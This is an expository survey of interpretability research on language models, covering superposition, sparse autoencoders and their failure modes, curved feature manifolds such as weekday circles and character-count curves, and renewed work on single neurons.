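Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent whether a text contains Arabic, DNA sequences or HTML code. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, so the three features have to overlap. If we space them evenly, 120 degrees apart, their directions are (1, 0) for Arabic, (−0.5, 0.87) for DNA and (−0.5, −0.87) for HTML.

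The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by taking a weighted sum of the activations along that feature's direction. When only the Arabic feature is active, the activations are (1, 0), which gives scores of 1 for Arabic and −0.5 for each of the others. The unwanted −0.5 scores are called interference. Because they are negative here, a ReLU sets them to zero.

| Features present | Activations | Scores (Arabic, DNA, HTML) | After ReLU |
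|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| DNA | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Arabic and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method fails when features occur together. When two are present, each comes out at half strength, and when three are present, they cancel out. Two or more features coincide in only 0.7% of texts if each is independently present in 5% of them, but in half of all texts if each is present in half, which makes the method nearly useless.

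The ReLU is essential. Without it, any single feature produces two errors of −0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. Ignoring HTML would be better, because the squared error would be 1 when HTML is present and 0 otherwise, an average of one third across the three features.

Neither neuron has a single meaning here. The first changes with all three features, and the second goes up for DNA and down for HTML. Adding neurons makes room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

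### What the toy models showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs x, in which each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network squeezed the features into fewer dimensions and tried to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

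Each column of W is one feature's direction. Training minimised the squared error for each feature, weighted by its importance. The researchers varied the sparsity S, the features' importance, how often features occurred together, and the number of features and dimensions. They also trained networks without the ReLU.

Those networks never represented more features than they had dimensions. Networks with the ReLU behaved the same way when every feature was always present, but not when features were sparse. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular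 pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove, so the network learned a negative constant b to push it below zero.

The arrangements changed abruptly. In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. In the triangle, a feature's squared length is 1, and the squared overlaps of all three features with its direction add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, so its share is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The measured shares clustered around such values, including one half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons. Features that occurred together tended to be at right angles, while those that never did tended to point in opposite directions.

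This showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not that language models use it, because the researchers had chosen the features and made them sparse. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would generalise.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two of the contexts, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours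 the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train language models with monosemantic neurons by forcing very few to be active at once, and this argument helped persuade them to give up that approach.

### The sparse autoencoder

They turned instead to a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they trained on the activations of the first. For an activation vector x, the SAE's encoder calculates how active each of its units, or latents, should be:

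fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions, one for each latent:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

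Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its MLP. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons, on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of their analysis used an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons.

Apart from its encoder, this is the model that Olshausen and Field had applied to photographs in 1996.

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder |
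|---|---|---|
| Input | patch of pixels, I | activation vector, x |
| Dictionary entry | pattern, φᵢ | direction, dᵢ |
| Amount of that entry | coefficient, aᵢ | activation, fᵢ, never negative |
| Error | squared differences, added over pixels | squared differences, added over neurons |
| Penalty | λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ) | λ Σ fᵢ |
| How to find the amounts | a new search for each patch | one weighted sum and a ReLU for each latent |

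The penalties can even be identical, because Olshausen and Field also tried the absolute value for S. The encoder makes an SAE fast enough for billions of vectors, but less accurate than a search. An SAE that uses the three directions from the triangle as both its encoder weights and its dictionary recovers Arabic alone perfectly. When Arabic and DNA are both present, it gives each an activation of 0.5, so the vector it rebuilds is half the right length. A search would find the correct activations, 1 and 1. No choice of weights and constants would make this encoder get every combination right.

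Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder for its speed and because a thorough search might recover features that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, does roughly what one MLP layer can do.

### Latents against neurons

One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Fixing the latent at a high value made the model write Arabic. No neuron was as specific to Arabic, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. We would expect this mixing from the toy models, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

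To find out whether such latents were typical, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered weak activations as well as strong ones. The median score was 12 for latents, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant that he couldn't guess what they represented. Latents also did better in automated tests. When a language model had to predict from a description which words a unit made more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

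Ratings from a single team member are weak evidence, but the gap is large. Part of the gap may be due to the number of units, since each of 4,096 latents can cover a narrower range than each of 512 neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had independently worked on the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Many of this SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that the richer latents from the original model reflected what it had learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that automated scores don't detect this difference. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects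 anything learned.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token.

The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Greek and Russian. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. This resembles the way a concept cell responds to both a person's face and their written name.

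The researchers then fixed the latent at ten times its highest recorded activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public demonstration in which Claude's answers kept returning to the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code. Raising it made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and setting it to a negative value made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the error. These tests show that the directions influence behaviour in the expected way, though the tests used strengths that never occur in normal use.

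Most latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that 82% of latents in a random sample had no activity correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The name "Golden Gate Bridge latent" is less well supported. It fits the strong activations, but the latent also activated weakly for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually isn't about the bridge when this latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that weak activations are less specific, but argued that the strongest ones affect the model most. That reasonably supports using the name to describe the latent's main effect, but a safety monitor that treated any activation as a mention of the bridge would mostly raise false alarms. The team also had trouble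 measuring how often a latent is inactive when its concept is present.

### A dictionary of cardinal cells

Each latent closely resembles one of Barlow's cardinal cells. Only a small subset of a very large number of latents is active at any moment, and each stands for something about as complex as a word. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a latent's activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, as Barlow's fifth dogma proposed for neurons.

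Latents also work in combination, as Barlow said his cells would. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. Combinations of other latents could represent the rest, just as a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together identify New York City. Dictionaries are therefore not collections of grandmother cells. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) equates sparse coding with the grandmother cell theory, and so overlooks codes that combine units in this way.

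The underlying neurons use a distributed code, as Hinton and his colleagues defined it. The direction for Arabic has substantial weights on at least 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. So researchers who moved from neurons to dictionaries gave up Barlow's claim about cells but kept the assumption that each concept has its own unit.

SAEs can't test that assumption, because their training builds it in. They describe any set of activations as a sum of separate units, just as principal components analysis finds a set of directions in any data. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), treats sparsity as a principle common to brains and AI. His adviser, Gabriel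 Kreiman, had recommended in 2010 that neuroscientists measure sparseness and stop arguing over labels.

The binding problem also applies to dictionaries. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) note in *From superposition to sparse codes* that a sum of directions for colours and shapes doesn't show which colour goes with which shape.

### Splitting, absorption and missing pieces

A dictionary's units depend on its size. The smallest of Claude's three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three when the dictionary grew from 512 latents to 4,096.

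Bricken and colleagues suggested that splitting occurs because the model has clusters of very similar features, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. They therefore did not regard it as a failure. The distinct roles of the three base64 latents supported this explanation. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. But if every dictionary is a summary, we can't use any of them to determine how many concepts the model has. This again raises the question of what counts as one thing, which Plaut and McClelland asked about slices of toast. Some researchers think that splitting reflects curved features rather than clusters, and that an SAE has to use several latents to represent each curve.

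Absorption is harder to defend. It happens when a latent for something specific activates in place of a more general one. Suppose a model has one direction for chemical elements and another, at right angles, for lithium, and every mention of lithium involves both. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions can represent the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE's loss is therefore lower with a merged lithium latent, and the latent for elements doesn't activate on lithium. It looks like a reliable detector of elements but has exceptions that are hard to predict. Because the penalty causes absorption, a larger dictionary doesn't fix it.

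SAEs also leave much unexplained. Those for Claude failed to account for up to 35% of the variance in its activations. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. But larger dictionaries bring diminishing returns. In the dictionary with 34 million latents, about 65% were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

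If dictionaries recorded features that really exist in a model, repeated training should find the same ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bricken and colleagues compared two language models trained from different random starting points and found a median correlation of 0.72 between a latent and its closest match, against 0.46 for neurons. Later work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, cited by Klindt and colleagues, found that different SAEs do not always learn the same latents.

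Practical comparisons with other methods weakened the case for SAEs most. In early 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, which compared ways to detect and steer concepts in language models. SAEs were worse at detecting a concept than a simple method that takes labelled examples and subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it. Writing an instruction in the prompt also steered models better than SAEs did. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained on labelled activations beat SAEs at recognising harmful requests, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority.

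Defenders of SAEs can answer that these methods need someone to name the concept and collect examples first. An SAE needs neither, so it can find things like the third base64 latent. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't help when people already know what to monitor, as in many safety applications.

### Could a better dictionary work?

Klindt and colleagues argue that the underlying idea is sound and that the SAE's simple encoder may cause some of its failures. They start from a theorem that Patrik Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. In the theorem, hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is in the scene, produce pictures, and a network turns the pictures into activations. Both steps are complicated, but if the network classifies the pictures as well as possible, then under certain assumptions the activations are weighted sums of the hidden variables.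 Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of an elephant and one of a pink ball, whose activation vectors add up to roughly the vector for a picture of both.

The next step uses compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N variables are present at once, we can recover them from M activations with high probability as long as M exceeds a constant multiple of

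K × log(N/K)

For 34 million variables with 300 present at once, this comes to about 3,500 dimensions, leaving out the constant. That is close to the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, so recovering the variables is not obviously hopeless. But an SAE's encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery, as the small triangle example shows. Klindt and colleagues report that more powerful encoders recover the variables better and produce more interpretable latents. They suspect that poor encoders also help explain why dictionaries differ. Bricken and colleagues' worry applies here too, since a powerful encoder might find variables that the model itself can't use.

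The argument has a gap that its authors acknowledge. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, but under superposition there are fewer. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, October 2026) showed that if a network has fewer dimensions than its task requires, the best activations are generally not weighted sums of the variables, so a dictionary of directions is the wrong tool. In a test with eight required dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones whenever the network had fewer than eight. The variables can still be recovered if the correct answers depend on only a limited number of combinations of them, the network has a dimension for each combination, and no two sparse sets of variables produce the same combinations. Nobody knows whether language models meet these conditions.

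Zhou and Klindt also proved that, under their assumptions about the data, each neuron ends up representing one variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, its activations can't be negative and large activations are penalised. They offer this as a possible explanation of grandmother cells.

By late 2026, SAEs were a standard method with well-known faults. In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover SAEs alongside newer relatives such as transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. They list failure modes including dead and duplicate latents, splitting, absorption and instability between runs, and treat it as an open question whether such methods can provide a complete understanding of a model. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to challenge the superposition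 hypothesis.

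## Curved features in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each concept its own direction. This works well for concepts that are simply present or absent, such as Arabic script, but less well for the days of the week, which form a cycle. From 2024, researchers reported that language models arrange such concepts along curves, similar to the ring traced by the activity of head-direction cells in mice. It remained to be shown whether the models use these curves and how SAEs represent them.

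### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They called a feature irreducible if no shift or rotation of the coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never present together. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions, but if they vary independently, we can treat them as two features. Dog breeds could take up many dimensions, but if only one breed is present at a time, each can have its own direction. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possibilities for its vertical position.

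Engels et al. (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three groups each formed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

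The plots are weak evidence by themselves, because Engels and colleagues showed the pairs of dimensions that looked most circular. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would get by guessing, so a model can have a circular feature without being able to calculate with it.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered about 30 of the 49 questions correctly. In these models, the researchers moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore use the position on the circle to identify which day the question is about.

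A model can represent the months in a circle without moving around that circle to find an answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B has to name the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. They copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, which work together on months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 7 or 12.

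### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a curve plays a larger role. Many documents have lines of fixed width, and a language model has to predict where each line ends. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a new line. The input doesn't include the number of characters in each token, so the model has to learn to count them.

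The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A dictionary of 10 million latents, learned by a method related to the SAE, included ten that each responded to a different range of counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and together the ten closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks.

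Gurnee and colleagues compared these latents to place cells on a one-dimensional track. Latents for higher counts also respond to wider ranges, as in biological representations of number. Other latents respond to the distance left before the end of the line, and the researchers compared these to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. They acknowledged that the analogies are imperfect. One difference is that place cells are individual neurons and latents are not.

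Interventions provide evidence that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The model detects the end of a line by comparing the current count with the line's width, which it represents on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. An attention head multiplies the activations at the current token and the earlier line break each by a matrix, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the head pays to the earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices twist one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

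A simplified version uses a circle on which each character takes up 2 degrees. If the head turns the count forward by 8 characters, the dot product is

score = cos(2° × (width − count − 8))

For a width of 50, the score is 0.28 at 5 characters, 0.72 at 20 and 1 at 42. For a width of 100, the same head's score peaks at 92. If counts and widths were represented on a straight line, the dot product would multiply count by width and would not peak near the end of the line of text. This comparison therefore needs at least two dimensions.

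The peak is broad, and one head in Claude gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model combines several heads with different offsets to distinguish such cases. It represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers intervened on the number of characters left, but their evidence for the flat boundary is only that it predicts line breaks fairly well in real text.

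T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports latents in open models with hill-shaped tuning curves for position, and notes that automatic labels often fail to describe what these latents do.

### Two ways to describe a circle

The ten counting latents divide up a curve between them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, investigated whether SAEs generally do this. They began with a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

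x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Each mᵢ is a point on one manifold, fᵢ places that manifold in activation space, and the sum covers the few manifolds relevant to the input. For example, the activation for a sentence about a hot Tuesday might be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual picture of one direction per concept. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that language models fit the formula exactly.

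An SAE can represent the weekday circle with two perpendicular directions that all the days share, or with seven detectors, one for each day. The table shows how much activity each method needs when the days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1.

| Day | Amounts of the two shared directions | Total size | Active detector | Its activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 0 | 1 | Monday | 1 |
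| Tuesday | 0.62, 0.78 | 1.41 | Tuesday | 1 |
| Wednesday | −0.22, 0.97 | 1.20 | Wednesday | 1 |
| Thursday | −0.90, 0.43 | 1.33 | Thursday | 1 |
| Friday | −0.90, −0.43 | 1.33 | Friday | 1 |
| Saturday | −0.22, −0.97 | 1.20 | Saturday | 1 |
| Sunday | 0.62, −0.78 | 1.41 | Sunday | 1 |

Both methods rebuild all seven points perfectly. Total activity averages 1.27 with the shared directions and is 1 with the detectors, so training an SAE with a penalty on total activity will favour the detectors if the SAE has enough latents. Latent activations also can't be negative, so the SAE would need four latents to represent the two shared directions, a positive and a negative one for each.

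A detector for Monday can be as simple as the latent ReLU(2.66x − 1.66), where x is the position along Monday's direction. Its activation is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, both days' detectors have an activation of about 0.74. Each detector therefore has a bump-shaped tuning curve that overlaps with its neighbours', although the SAE's objective has no term for tuning curves.

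Someone inspecting the latents can easily name the seven detectors, but the names don't reveal that the model places the days on a circle. The two shared directions preserve that circle, although neither stands for a particular day.

### Dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, as each of the seven detectors does. In dilution, several overlapping latents are active at every point, and the SAE uses many more latents than the manifold has dimensions.

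They first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present at a time. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they could use about four latents per input. With fewer, they split the manifolds across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, they diluted them.

The researchers then examined five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Two suitable directions would have been nearly enough for a circle if an SAE had captured it, but the reconstructions kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied. The SAEs had therefore diluted the manifolds, spreading each one across more latents than it had dimensions.

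The tuning curves showed a similar mixture. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some responded to a particular last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but their joint activity on any one manifold was very similar. Two SAEs can divide up the same curve differently, which may explain part of the instability that other researchers found when they trained SAEs repeatedly.

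### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has spread a manifold over many latents, researchers need a way to find the latents that belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents with similar directions, but this can fail even for the weekday circle. The two shared directions are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero, and the detectors for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions.

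Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Elad Schneidman and colleagues had applied it to populations of biological neurons in 2006. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of any pattern of activity is then proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum covers each pair of latents once. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two latents. With only two latents, the coupling is

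J = ¼ ln [(P(both) × P(neither)) / (P(only i) × P(only j))]

Suppose two latents are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on 1% of tokens and the coupling J is 0. If both are active on 9%, J is about 1.7, and if both are active on 0.1%, J is about −0.6. With more latents, fitting all the couplings together removes links between pairs that a third latent explains.

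Capture should produce positive couplings, because the same latents are active everywhere on the manifold. Shattering should produce negative couplings, because when one latent is active, the others are not. Dilution gives a mixture of the two. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the strength of their couplings and ignored the sign.

In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings clearly separated the three sets, but similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active when another is, also worked well, so the test doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a new group that seems to track how imprecise a scientific measurement is, though the only evidence for this manifold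 is its shape and the texts that activate it. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", because latents with mixed selectivity obscure the pattern.

### Steering along a curve

To test whether Llama uses these manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues changed its activations without going through an SAE. They gave it a sentence about the temperature outside, ending in "which is", and moved the activation in small steps from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next. The most likely next words changed gradually from "freezing" to "burning". They ran similar tests for age, years, colours and days. Their evidence for curves representing formality, sentence length and political bias is geometric.

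Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two ways of steering the same model between concepts. When they steered along a curve fitted through the weekdays, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. When they steered in a straight line, the most likely answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely near the midpoint than any single concept.

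The first result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers had drawn the curve through the average activation for each answer, in order, so it had to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Their reverse experiment is more informative. They searched for activations that would make the model's output change in the natural order, and the path they found followed the curve.

None of this shows that the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues suggested that these points represent time, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on a plot and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time,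 such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day on the ring changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not by position between weekdays.

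When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation also tended to stay near the line from the centre of the ring to one of the two days, rather than in the gap between them. As the sentences became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre. Its distance from the centre reflected confidence, much as Barlow believed a cell's firing rate does.

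Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed. When they did this in layer 2, later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if the model were switching among seven states. The change was smoother when they intervened in layer 28, close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues had worked at layer 28, so their smooth transitions don't show that the model treats the ring as continuous.

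These experiments favour seven local detectors as a description of weekdays, but they don't show whether similar detectors would describe other concepts. A week has seven separate days, whereas temperature and colour vary continuously, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test either. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses.

### Could tiling use up a dictionary?

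If an SAE can always divide a curve more finely, a larger dictionary might only add more latents for common curves. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined this possibility in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They modeled training as placing each extra latent where it would reduce the loss most. For example, if a manifold is relevant to 10% of tokens and one more latent would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001, the average loss across all tokens would fall by 0.0001. A latent for a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens could reduce the average loss by at most about 0.00001, even if it removed that concept's entire loss of 1, so the SAE would reduce its loss more by adding another latent for the common manifold.

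The general result depends on two rates. If we rank features by how common they are, the frequency of the ith is proportional to i^−(1+α). With n latents assigned to a feature, the remaining loss is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

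Michaud and colleagues saw SAEs tile an artificial circle with dozens of latents, but they did not observe this in SAEs trained on real models and left open whether it happens there. When they also varied the artificial points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. This may be because a detector with a fixed threshold, like the Monday detector described earlier, misses Monday at half strength and responds wrongly to Tuesday at double strength. Engels and colleagues had found that the strength of the weekday feature varies in GPT-2.

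Other evidence counts against the worst case. Finely tiled curves should produce many latents with almost identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2. Such pairs were more common in an SAE for InceptionV1, though some may simply have been duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues reported that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Dilution in Llama shows that SAEs use more latents than necessary to represent curves, but not that curves take up most of a dictionary.

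### The case for keeping directions

Some of the curves may owe their shape to how researchers looked for them. Bhalla and colleagues mostly used templates in which only one quantity changed, so that quantity would account for most of the variation in a plot. Critics of neural manifolds had raised the same objection to experiments with simple tasks. An experiment with natural text partly addresses this objection for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that ended in a weekday and made six copies of each, one for each of the other days. After they subtracted the average of the seven versions, the activations formed seven clusters around a ring. The circular order therefore doesn't come from the templates, but there were still gaps between the clusters.

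Projection can also add structure. Gurnee and colleagues built an artificial ring of points in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its neighbours. Projecting the ring into five dimensions produced ripples like those in the character-count curve. We should therefore expect ripples when a model fits many values into a few dimensions, and they needn't have a meaning of their own. Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

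Researchers can still use directions to describe a feature that is truly curved. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles lie in flat, two-dimensional subspaces, so two directions are enough to specify any point. The curve representing character count needs about six directions. These findings contradict the idea that every concept has one direction, but not the broader idea that activations are sums of contributions from different subspaces.

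Local latents can also be the best way to find a curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks without a dictionary and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. From the latents, they learned that the model tracks the character count and the line width separately. They then used the curves to explain more simply how attention heads compare the two, which they describe as reducing a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. But they could draw those curves only because they knew which quantities to vary. For the steps that led the model to predict the word "aluminum", they had no such quantity and relied on the latents alone.

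## The renewed case for single neurons, 2026

Researchers must train a sparse autoencoder before using it, and it introduces errors of its own. In 2026 several groups went back to studying the language model's own neurons, against the usual advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from October, describes a consensus that interpreting a model requires moving beyond the "neuron-as-a-unit" approach to a learned set of sparse features.

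### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues measured how many units a model needs for the simple task of making a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Harder examples put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a task. To test a proposed circuit, the researchers fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verbs. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest alone. Call these two gaps m(circuit) and m(rest), and let m(all) and m(none) be the gaps with every unit working and with every unit fixed. Then

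faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything fixed, 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.4 with only the rest working. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness 0.1. Both measures are necessary because networks can be redundant. If two groups of neurons can each do the whole job, either group alone is perfectly faithful, but its completeness is close to 1 because the other group can still do the job without it.

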